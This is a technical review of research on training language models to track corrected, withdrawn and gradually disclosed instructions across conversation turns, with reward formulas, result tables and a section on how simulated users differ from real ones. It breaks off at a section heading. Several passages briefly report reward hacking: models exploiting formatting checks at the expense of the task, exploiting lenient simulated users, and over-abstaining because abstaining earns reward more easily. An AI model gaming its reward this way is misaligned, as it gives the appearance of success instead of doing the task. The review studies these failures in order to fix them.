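1. GPT-4o splits a maths problem into a question and its conditions.
2. GPT-4o changes the numbers in the conditions. The user opens with the question and these false conditions, so the request looks complete.
3. The user supplies the true conditions one per turn, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, writes the assistant's replies.
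4. The researchers keep the conversation only if the model they want to train does better with all the correct information in one prompt than with the conversation.
5. That model writes eight final answers to each conversation, and GRPO compares their rewards.

The training also includes conversations with disclosures, in which the user first asks the bare question and then adds one condition per turn. For the Qwen models, the final set had 400 conversations with disclosures and 100 with corrections.

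The reward for a final answer of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) is

$$R = R_{\text{v}} + \alpha R_{\text{s}}, \qquad R_{\text{s}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t}\right)\right)^{1/n}$$

$R_{\text{v}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{s}}$, the "anchor", measures how likely the untrained model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would be to write the same answer if it had read the full correct request $i^{\text{full}}$ instead of the conversation. It is an average probability per token, so it doesn't penalize long answers. The weight $\alpha$ is 1/8, which is one divided by the number of answers in the group.

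Suppose a guest asks what three nights at 140 euros will cost, then corrects this to four nights at 120 euros. An answer that uses the corrected figures might have token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 under the full request, which gives an anchor of 0.87 and a total reward of 1.11. An answer that uses an old figure might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.9, which gives an anchor of 0.20 and a total reward of 0.03.

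Real answers are much longer, so a single unlikely token changes the anchor less. In a 200-token answer where the other tokens have probability 0.9, one token at 0.01 lowers the anchor only from 0.90 to 0.88. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even small differences affect training when all eight answers are right or all are wrong. Plain GRPO gets no signal from these groups because their rewards are identical. In a mixed group, the small $\alpha$ guarantees that every correct answer still gets a positive advantage.

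### Results on corrected problems

The table gives accuracy (%) on maths problems after the user has corrected the conditions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 66.9 | 81.4 | 58.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 51.9 |
| Preference training | 56.8 | 52.2 | 80.1 | 36.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 73.4 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 62.0 |
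| RLSTA | 74.5 | 82.2 | 89.8 | 64.0 |

Plain GRPO improved all four models, by 10 points on average. The anchor added less than one further point on average, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better without it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on these conversations with a reward for the right answer. The anchor helped more with disclosures, where RLSTA beat plain GRPO by about six points on average in maths.

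Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate a correct single-prompt answer placed at the end of the conversation. DPO, a preference-training method, taught them to favour that answer over their own wrong one. Supervised fine-tuning made three of the four models worse at handling corrections, and DPO made all four worse. But supervised fine-tuning improved all four on maths with disclosures, which made up most of the training data. The models may have learned to build on earlier turns, which helps with disclosures but hurts when those turns are wrong.

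The corrections are unusually thorough because GPT-4o had to alter the numbers in every condition, and the later turns restate all the conditions correctly. A model could therefore ignore every condition in the opening message and still solve the problem. This is like a hotel guest replacing the city, the number of nights and the price limit one after another, whereas "make it Porto" changes only the city and leaves the other conditions in force. The test can detect stale anchoring, but not whether a model drops conditions the user never corrected.

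The disclosure conversations partly make up for this during training, since a model that followed only the latest message would fail them. But they don't teach the model to keep some conditions from a message while discarding others.

### How far the training carries over

Training with RLSTA on maths alone also improved results on programming tasks. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.0% to 55.2%, compared with 47.2% after plain GRPO, and the other three models gained four to seven points. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested code only with disclosures, so these gains don't show that a model trained on maths problems with corrections would follow a user's correction on a programming task.

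The evidence on new orders of events is better. In one test, the user gave all the false conditions one by one and then corrected them in the same order. In another, the user corrected each false condition immediately after giving it. Neither pattern occurred in training, yet the three Qwen models tested gained between 6 and 28 points. Qwen3-4B gained the most, rising from 57.4% to 85.8% when the corrections came at the end. This comparison didn't include a plain GRPO model, so we can't tell how much the anchor contributed.

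The original version of Qwen3-4B can answer with or without reasoning first. Training it without reasoning raised its accuracy on corrected problems from 81.2% to 87.3% when it answered directly, and from 86.8% to 94.1% when it reasoned first. Accuracy on single prompts hardly changed for any of the models. After training, final answers still resembled the previous reply when the conversation had been going well, but noticeably less when it hadn't.

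### Training on someone else's conversation

RLSTA optimises only the last reply to a prepared conversation. Because the replies it is trained on never affect later turns, the model can't learn to avoid a premature answer or to confirm a correction before going on. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, takes the same approach to instructions that build up over several turns.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how much this mismatch can cost. If the trained model's behaviour at turn $i$ differs by an amount $\varepsilon_i$ from that of the model that wrote the conversations, then the gap $D$ between their total rewards over $H$ turns has an upper limit:

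$$D \le R_{\max}\left[H\varepsilon_1 + (H-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + 2\varepsilon_{H-1} + \varepsilon_H\right]$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible in one turn. A difference in any turn can affect that turn and all later ones, so an early difference can affect more turns than a late one. If $\varepsilon_i$ is always 0.1, the limit is 1.5 times $R_{\max}$ for five turns and 5.5 times for ten, so doubling the length more than triples the limit. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller.

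Another comparison of the two kinds of training used Gemma-3-4B. In the maths task, the model helps a simulated student towards an answer. The editing task is scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a target document. Both tasks have a fixed correct result, so they test whether the model can recover from misunderstandings, not whether it can follow revised requests.

| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Document editing (BLEU) |
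|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Prepared conversations | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Live conversations, prompted simulator | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Live conversations, trained simulator | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Training on live conversations helped in maths, though results with the prompted simulator varied by several points between runs. In document editing, training with the same kind of simulator left the model worse than no training. Wang and colleagues explain that prompted simulators tend to accept flawed work, which a model can learn to exploit. Their better simulator was trained on conversations generated by a larger model playing the user. Letting a model shape the conversation therefore helps only if the simulated user reacts sensibly.

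RLSTA's gains carried over to one test in which GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose what to reveal next. RLSTA raised Llama-3.1-8B's maths accuracy from 44.3% to 65.4%, compared with 43.3% for CollabLLM. However, this simulated user only disclosed details and did not correct earlier ones.

### Learning to wait

Training a model not to answer too soon is another way to stop it from building on a bad answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* with a method called RLAAR. They split maths and programming problems into pieces, and a script reveals one piece per turn. The model being trained writes every reply, so RLAAR, unlike RLSTA, applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations.

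In most conversations, the script reveals every piece of information, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In about a tenth, the script stops early, and the model gets a reward of 1 only if it abstains in its last reply. Since the model can't tell which conversations will stop early, it has to judge at each turn whether it has enough information to answer.

The model rarely succeeds in long conversations at first, so training begins with complete problems and moves on to problems split into two pieces, then three, up to five. The model advances when its average reward reaches 80% of what it earned on complete problems. After the last stage, the number of pieces varies at random. Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of its single-prompt accuracy in conversation with this gradual increase, compared with 63.2% without it.

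The share of conversations that stop early matters even more. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results.

| Conversations that stop early | Single-prompt accuracy kept in conversation (%) | Abstains when information is missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

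A little practice in abstaining improves both measures, but too much makes the model abstain even when it has everything it needs, because abstaining is the easier way to earn reward.

RLAAR and RLSTA do about equally well when users disclose the details of a request over several turns. Qwen2.5-7B kept 76.4% of its single-prompt performance after RLAAR and 74.4% after RLSTA, averaged over four kinds of task. RLSTA did better in maths and tool calls, while RLAAR, whose training included programming problems, did better in code and database queries. Prompting the RLSTA model to wait for all the details raised its average to 77.3%.

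Abstaining is little use when a request looks complete but turns out to be wrong. If a guest asks for three nights in Lisbon under 150 euros with breakfast, nothing is missing, and a good assistant should start searching. When the guest later says "Make it Porto", the assistant already has an answer to replace. It could have avoided that answer only by not acting on a clear request, and the same policy would withhold answers from all the guests who never change their minds.

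Reflection AI's reward for factual questions illustrates the same point. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the model does best to answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half. If 30% of guests with complete requests later correct them, a competent assistant should still answer at once, because its answer will be right for the other 70%. It then needs to know how to change the answer when a guest does make a correction, which practice in waiting doesn't directly teach. However, Li and colleagues didn't test corrections, and their model may have learned something about recovering from its own earlier replies because it had to continue from them.

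### Learning word by word from a complete prompt

A single reward provides little information about which part of an answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues trained models on accepted and rejected changes using the distillation described earlier, which gives feedback on each word. This feedback comes from a teacher, a frozen copy of the model that receives the current request in one prompt, much like RLSTA's anchor.

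They also compared distillation with supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over four models.

| Conversation | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted change | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Accepted change, then eight neutral questions | 37.4 | 41.6 | 48.4 |
| Rejected change | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Four rejected changes | 26.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 |

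For accepted changes, distillation gained about ten points and imitation two. Most of distillation's advantage remained after eight further questions, which suggests the model kept applying the change. For rejected changes, imitation did at least as well as distillation. Imitation also didn't reduce average performance on accepted changes, unlike the supervised fine-tuning in the RLSTA experiments. The mix of conversations may explain this difference, since accepted changes made up a quarter of the data here, while corrections made up only a fifth of the RLSTA data.

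Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, use a similar method for disclosures and report that models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance. They make the teacher's prompt by joining the pieces of the request, while *MAIGO* (2026) gives the teacher a history without the assistant's replies. Neither approach is enough when the user changes a request, because "Lisbon" and "make it Porto" both stay in the text, so someone must first work out the current request. Chen and colleagues could supply it because they wrote the changes themselves, and RLSTA's full prompt also depends on knowing it. Training on real conversations would need a reliable way to reconstruct the current request.

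### Whole conversations with frequent revisions

The closest thing to a direct test is a small experiment by Tack and colleagues, who used their benchmark's method to turn GSM8K maths problems into conversations with revisions and task switches. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these conversations with GRPO for fewer than 50 steps, counting a whole conversation as a success if the answer at the last turn was correct.

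Accuracy on conversations with changing requests rose from 64.0% to 76.0%, while accuracy on single prompts rose from 94.0% to 95.0%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 19. That is a large gain for such a short run, and there is no sign that it made the model worse at ordinary problem solving.

Tack and colleagues call the result preliminary. They report one model and one kind of task, and don't separate revisions from task switches, which hurt performance far more in their main tests. The training and test conversations were built the same way, so the model may partly have learned to recognise their phrasing. They also don't compare the result with GRPO on disclosures alone, so some of the 12 points could come from practice with long conversations in general.

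Larger training runs have included changing instructions but have not measured their effect. Reflection AI trained its Beam model partly in an environment where instructions change and one can replace another, but it does not report results for replacements separately. In the tool-use part of this training, 59% of tasks involved a simulated user. These conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, but the simulated users' role was to answer the assistant's questions and disclose details.

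A more informative experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with a simulated user who often revises requests and one with a user who only discloses details, then test both on requests where a revision changes only one condition. It would have to report relapse and persistence separately, since an improvement in either could raise final accuracy.

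## Why can training a model to obey instructions make it keep withdrawn ones?

Training can make a model better at following the rules still in force but worse at dropping the ones a user has withdrawn. Varshney and Yadav found this in *StateWise*, which measures persistence and relapse in the same conversations. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on scripted dialogues, using supervised and preference training, not reinforcement learning.

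### Scoring both errors in one dialogue

A program writes each dialogue as a series of edits in which the user adds, amends or withdraws formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. In half the dialogues, the user also asks an unrelated question and then returns to the task. Each dialogue lasts four to eight turns, has at most three rules in force at a time, and includes at least one amendment or withdrawal.

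Since the program knows every edit, it can compile the set of current rules $A_t$ and the set of withdrawn rules $W_t$ at each turn without human labelling. Amending a rule moves the old version into $W_t$, and reinstating a rule moves it back. Each rule comes with a checker, a small program that tests whether a reply $y_t$ satisfies it:

$$\text{persistence}_t = \frac{\text{rules in } A_t \text{ that } y_t \text{ satisfies}}{\text{rules in } A_t} \qquad \text{relapse}_t = \frac{\text{rules in } W_t \text{ that } y_t \text{ satisfies}}{\text{rules in } W_t}$$

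Relapse excludes old rules that replies often satisfy by chance, such as a ban on a particular word, which about 95% of ordinary replies avoid. It also excludes any old rule that the new one implies, such as a 100-word limit replaced by an 80-word limit.

Here is how a short invented dialogue would score:

| User | Current rules | Withdrawn rules | Reply | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
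| "Describe a hotel in Lisbon in three bullets and end with 'Enjoy your stay!'" | Three bullets; closing phrase | None | Three bullets, closing phrase | 2/2 | – |
| "Make it four bullets" | Four bullets; closing phrase | Three bullets | Four bullets, closing phrase | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| "Drop the closing phrase and write in capitals" | Four bullets; capitals | Three bullets; closing phrase | Four bullets in ordinary type, closing phrase | 1/2 | 1/2 |
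| "Now do one in Porto" | Four bullets; capitals | Three bullets; closing phrase | Four bullets in capitals | 2/2 | 0/2 |

The third reply makes both errors. Varshney and Yadav count a conversation as successful only if every reply follows all the current rules and none of the withdrawn ones, so this one fails, though a test of the last reply alone would give it full marks. They also report the two rates separately, because a model that ignored every rule would hardly ever relapse.

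### Stating the rules without obeying them

The supervised training had two stages. Llama-3.1-8B first learned from about 9,200 examples of three kinds: following rules in a single prompt, listing a dialogue's current and withdrawn rules, and replying when given the correct lists. It then wrote its own lists and replies for new dialogues. Varshney and Yadav kept a turn for further training only if the lists were exactly right and the reply obeyed every current rule without relapsing into a withdrawn one.

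The table gives persistence and relapse (%) on 240 conversations with familiar rule types and on 300 held-out conversations, which include six rule types that never appeared in training.

| Model | Familiar: persistence | Familiar: relapse | Held-out: persistence | Held-out: relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.5 | 11.0 | 79.9 | 13.0 |
| Trained on single prompts only | 85.6 | 14.8 | 84.7 | 16.4 |
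| Both supervised stages | 93.7 | 25.8 | 85.3 | 24.6 |
| Supervised and preference training | 90.4 | 4.2 | 83.4 | 9.4 |

After both supervised stages, the model listed the current and withdrawn rules exactly right on 92% of turns with familiar rule types, but it followed withdrawn rules in those conversations more than twice as often as before. Relapse nearly doubled on the held-out conversations, from 13.0% to 24.6%. The model's lists were right on only 51% of turns there, though, so some of those relapses may come from confusion about which rules applied. The conversations with familiar rule types are therefore better evidence that a model can record a withdrawal correctly and still follow the withdrawn rule.

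Training taught the model to keep a list, which it couldn't do before. When Varshney and Yadav asked the untrained model to keep one, it got the list right on 0.3% of turns, and writing the list lowered persistence from 79% to 59%.

Larger models can also state rules that they break. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models a research brief with fixed requirements, then pressed them over several turns to make the proposal more novel or add a component. When asked during the task, the models restated the requirements with 97.3% accuracy. But with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B) of a model's final proposals stretched or broke a requirement it had just restated. GPT-5.4 judged much more harshly, with a range of 42.1% to 98.7%, so the exact rates are unreliable. These requirements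 were all still in force, so the study supports the claim that models can break rules they can state, but not the finding about withdrawn rules.

### Why removing the bad examples did not help

Varshney and Yadav's explanation is that the filter removes relapses from the training data, so training makes good replies more likely but never penalizes relapses.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that copied the filtered examples perfectly would never relapse. Something in the training must also have increased relapse, most likely by teaching the model a general habit of obeying any formatting rule that appears in the conversation. Training on single prompts, where every rule applies, raised both persistence and relapse, even though those prompts contained no withdrawals.

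The filter also removed many of the most useful cases, so the model got less practice in situations where it tended to relapse. The model had four attempts at each turn, and if all four failed, the researchers discarded the turn and ended the dialogue there. In the second stage, relapse was a reason for discarding 887 turns, and breaking a current rule was a reason for discarding 411.

Part of the measured rise may be coincidence. Relapses after supervised training were concentrated on rules such as avoiding commas, avoiding digits and writing a set number of sentences. Varshney and Yadav used the untrained model's unconstrained answers to estimate how often replies satisfy such rules by chance. That estimate may be too low for a trained model, because a model that has learned to keep to word limits writes shorter replies, which are more likely to contain no commas or digits even if it no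 longer follows the old rule.

Training only on good examples works well for some other tasks. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it matched or beat more complex methods on reasoning problems. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that only penalising wrong answers could also improve a model's reasoning, and kept its answers more varied. The penalty may matter more than usual for relapse, because a reply can obey a current rule and a withdrawn one at the same time, whereas in maths learning the right answer makes the wrong one less likely.

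### Learning from pairs of replies

To supply the missing signal, Varshney and Yadav had the model write several replies to the same turn and paired a reply that relapsed with one that passed every check. In the dialogue above, one reply to the third message might keep "Enjoy your stay!" and the other leave it out. They then trained the model with DPO, which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

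Here $y^+$ is the good reply and $y^-$ the relapse. $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes both replies more likely by the same factor, the loss stays at 0.69. If the log-probability of the good reply rises by 2 and that of the relapse falls by 8, the bracket is 10 and the loss drops to 0.31. A general habit of obeying every rule therefore gains nothing, because it raises both replies together. (A smaller extra term also rewards the good reply directly.)

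This stage took 59 training steps and 17 minutes. It reduced relapse on held-out conversations from 24.6% to 9.4%, below the untrained model's 13.0%. With familiar rules, relapse fell to 4.2%, about what chance could produce. The model's lists did not become more accurate, so the improvement came from the model acting on them better.

Varshney and Yadav then changed the pairs to find out which ones mattered. The results (%) are for held-out conversations:

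| Pairs used in preference training | Persistence | Relapse | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Relapses and broken current rules | 83.4 | 9.4 | 37.0 |
| Relapses only | 82.7 | 14.2 | 34.3 |
| Broken current rules only | 88.1 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Both kinds, with half the labels swapped | 84.9 | 24.2 | 32.0 |

Swapping half the labels removed the benefit, so it did not come from extra training on the same text. Training only on pairs about current rules raised both persistence and relapse, as training on single prompts had. This is the study's clearest evidence that obeying current rules and dropping old ones need separate training examples. Training on both kinds of pairs worked better than training on relapse pairs alone, but it also used more pairs and about 40% more training steps.

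Relapse also fell from supervised to preference training in a second training run of Llama (26.3% to 9.7%), with new phrasings (26.8% to 13.4%) and in Qwen2.5-7B (22.0% to 14.4%). But supervised training did not raise relapse in Qwen, which started at 23.0%. In the second Llama run, the final model's lower rate than the untrained model's (9.7% against 12.4%) could be due to chance.

DPO hurt performance in the RLSTA experiments, where the preferred answer came from a single complete prompt. In *StateWise*, the model wrote both replies to the same conversation, so each pair isolates the relapse more cleanly, which may explain the different results.

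### A list of rules not to follow

A developer could leave the model untrained and have a program insert an up-to-date list of rules before each user message, much as Zhu's ReBIND does. When the list contained only the current rules, untrained Llama's persistence on held-out conversations rose to 87.7%, while relapse stayed near its usual level, at 14.8%. When the list also included the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 38.0% and persistence was no better.

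Varshney and Yadav think that mentioning a rule primes the model to follow it, even when the mention is negative. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found something similar in open models told not to mention a word. The word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text, although the largest recent model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from that of mentioning it, but *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares the two. A forbidden concept was generally less detectable in the models' internal states than one the prompt simply mentioned, but far more detectable than an absent one. The "do not follow" list probably does harm by repeating the old rules, with the heading cancelling only part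 of the effect.

The wording also matters. In Zhu's coding tests, a plain note about the withdrawal helped, but a sentence with a positive replacement helped more, reducing relapse from 13.5% to 4.7%. *StateWise* repeated its list before every message, and some entries must have read as double negatives, such as an instruction not to follow "no commas". "Commas are fine now" is probably safer for a small model.

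Models trained to write lists without the withdrawn rules relapsed about as often (27.6%) as models whose lists included them (25.4%), so priming doesn't explain why supervised training raised relapse.

### What the training cost

The trained model became worse at following instructions in general. On IFEval, a benchmark of single prompts with checkable instructions, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where users add instructions over three turns and never withdraw any, accuracy at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Most of this loss came from the supervised stages, which lowered the scores to 66.7% and 35.1%. Varshney and Yadav suggested mixing general instruction data into the training but did not try it.

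They did try averaging the weights of the trained and untrained models:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{untrained}} + \alpha(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{untrained}})$$

If a weight was 1.0 before training and 1.4 after it, then $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 1.2. The table shows the results as percentages, and the first three measures come from held-out conversations.

| $\alpha$ | Relapse | Persistence | Successful conversations | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
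|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 13.0 | 79.9 | 29.0 | 72.5 | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 88.5 | 41.3 | 70.6 | 40.7 |
| 0.75 | 12.5 | 85.7 | 39.7 | 68.6 | 37.4 |
| 1 (trained) | 9.4 | 83.4 | 37.0 | 66.0 | 33.6 |

The model halfway between the two regained most of the lost general ability, but it relapsed into following withdrawn rules about as often as the untrained model. It still succeeded in the most conversations, because its higher persistence outweighed its extra relapses. A developer who compared models only on overall success would choose it without noticing the relapses.

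### A separate penalty for withdrawn rules

*StateWise* suggests that reinforcement learning should reward models for obeying current instructions and separately penalize them for obeying withdrawn ones. This is an inference, because the study used no reinforcement learning and tested only formatting rules in small models. Stronger models may need the penalty less, since Zhu found no relapse in two of them.

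GRPO makes below-average replies less likely, so it can supply the signal that filtering lacks, but only if the reward penalizes relapse. When Reflection AI trains Beam on changing instructions, a judge gives the final reply 1 if it satisfies every active constraint and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, a reply with four bullets in capitals would score 1 whether or not it still ended with the withdrawn "Enjoy your stay!"

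Suppose a model writes eight replies to the third message in the dialogue above. Six obey both current rules, but three of those six also keep the closing phrase. The other two drop the phrase but break a current rule. The table shows the advantage that GRPO would give each reply, with and without a 0.5 deduction for relapse.

| Reply | Number | Current rules only | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
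| Obeys current rules, drops the phrase | 3 | +0.58 | +1.12 |
| Obeys current rules, keeps the phrase | 3 | +0.58 | −0.16 |
| Breaks a current rule, drops the phrase | 2 | −1.73 | −1.44 |

Deducting reward when a reply follows a withdrawn instruction makes such relapses slightly less likely, while breaking a current rule remains the worse error. Without the deduction, training reinforces relapses as strongly as replies that avoid them.

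The penalty matters for withdrawals, where nothing takes the old rule's place, and for changes where a reply can satisfy both versions. Other changes don't need it, because a reply that obeys the new rule has to break the old one. For example, a reply can't have both exactly three bullets and exactly four.

If the reward consisted only of such checks, a model could earn it with a useless reply. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found in *LIFT* that training on a common set of formatting checks often led models to exploit the checks at the expense of the task. Adding content requirements to the reward made this much less common. Reflection AI had the same problem with single prompts and added a judge to confirm that the reply addressed the request.

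Outside formatting, it is hard to decide what counts as a relapse. If a user says "forget the breakfast", penalising every later booking that includes breakfast would teach the assistant to avoid it. The verifier would have to check whether the assistant was still excluding hotels without breakfast, for instance by passing over a cheaper room that met all the remaining conditions.

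## How well do simulated users stand in for real ones?

Researchers use simulated users both to measure models and to train them, and a simulator that is poor for measurement can still work for training. If a model succeeds more often with simulated users than it would with real ones, the measurement overstates its performance. Training with GRPO, however, depends only on how the scores of rollouts of the same task compare. If a generous simulated user raises three scores from 3, 5 and 7 to 5, 7 and 9, the average is 2 points too high, but the advantages stay the same because each score is as far from the average as before.

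Simulated users can also give an accurate measure of an agent's success rate but still be poor for training. Simulated hotel guests might get the right room exactly as often as real guests do, but repeat every condition when they switch their request to Porto, so the agent gets little practice at remembering those conditions.

### Replacing the simulated customer with a person

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran the customer-service benchmark τ-bench with 451 people in place of its simulated user. Each participant read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played the customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then ran the same tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer. They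 did not train any models in the study.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. It succeeded less often with four simulators trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

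To compare behaviour, they counted how often various features appeared in the messages of people ($H$) and of each simulator ($M$), and scored the resemblance:

$$\text{resemblance} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

The table shows four features as a percentage of user messages, with the resemblance that follows from these rates.

| Feature | People | GPT-4o | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
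| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Polite words such as "please" | 15.3 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Signs of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 | 66.7 |
| Words that suggest a change of plan | 8.4 | 19.1 | 61.1 |

In one task, the agent asked for the customer's name and postcode. A participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish the task and GPT-4o took three.

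Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and satisfaction ratings into an index of realism from 0 to 100. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. General ability predicted realism poorly. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Their comparison predates GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model also imitated users poorly in the test by Gul and colleagues.

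The index compares only overall rates, so a simulated guest who changed city as often as real guests, but at random moments, would get a perfect score for that feature.

Telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors did not make it a better stand-in for real users overall. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

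Simulated users also rate the agent more leniently than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's verifier failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The participants may be wrong, since they can't see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. But their ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance hardly differed between passed and failed conversations, so a model trained only on the verifier's reward would learn little about what customers like.

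### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulated users are equally accurate for everyone. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

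The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. The rate with simulated users was 50%, because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. This small difference hides larger ones in opposite directions. On the tasks that always failed with simulated users, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues average their sizes:

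$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{i} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human attempts. The two levels above have gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points. Over all six levels, the error for American participants is 15.1 points.

The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to the method, because people cannot do worse than a simulated rate of 0%. A task that simulated users would complete 20% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 60% level. Simulated users completed about 68% of all retail tasks, so repeating the runs would more likely raise the rate for these tasks than lower it. But each level has only three tasks.

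The table shows the results by group. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Group | Age | Success with people (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SAE | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, SAE | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| US, SAE | 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
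| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Averaged over all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated rate of 50% was about right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because they recruited by race and dialect together, they can't tell whether the wording of the messages caused it. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in each of the others. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

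Changing the simulated user's prompt reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

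The choice of simulator also affects the score. The same GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the full set of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That 8.9-point difference is more than three times the 2.6-point gain from TARL's judge on the same benchmark's retail tasks.

Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than simulated ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures with people, compared with 48.9% of the simulated ones, and the user alone for 62.2%, compared with 40.0%. The people at fault had misunderstood the task or done only part of it. A developer who tests only with simulated users may therefore focus on the agent's errors and overlook the need to help confused customers.

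### Do simulated users make tasks easier?

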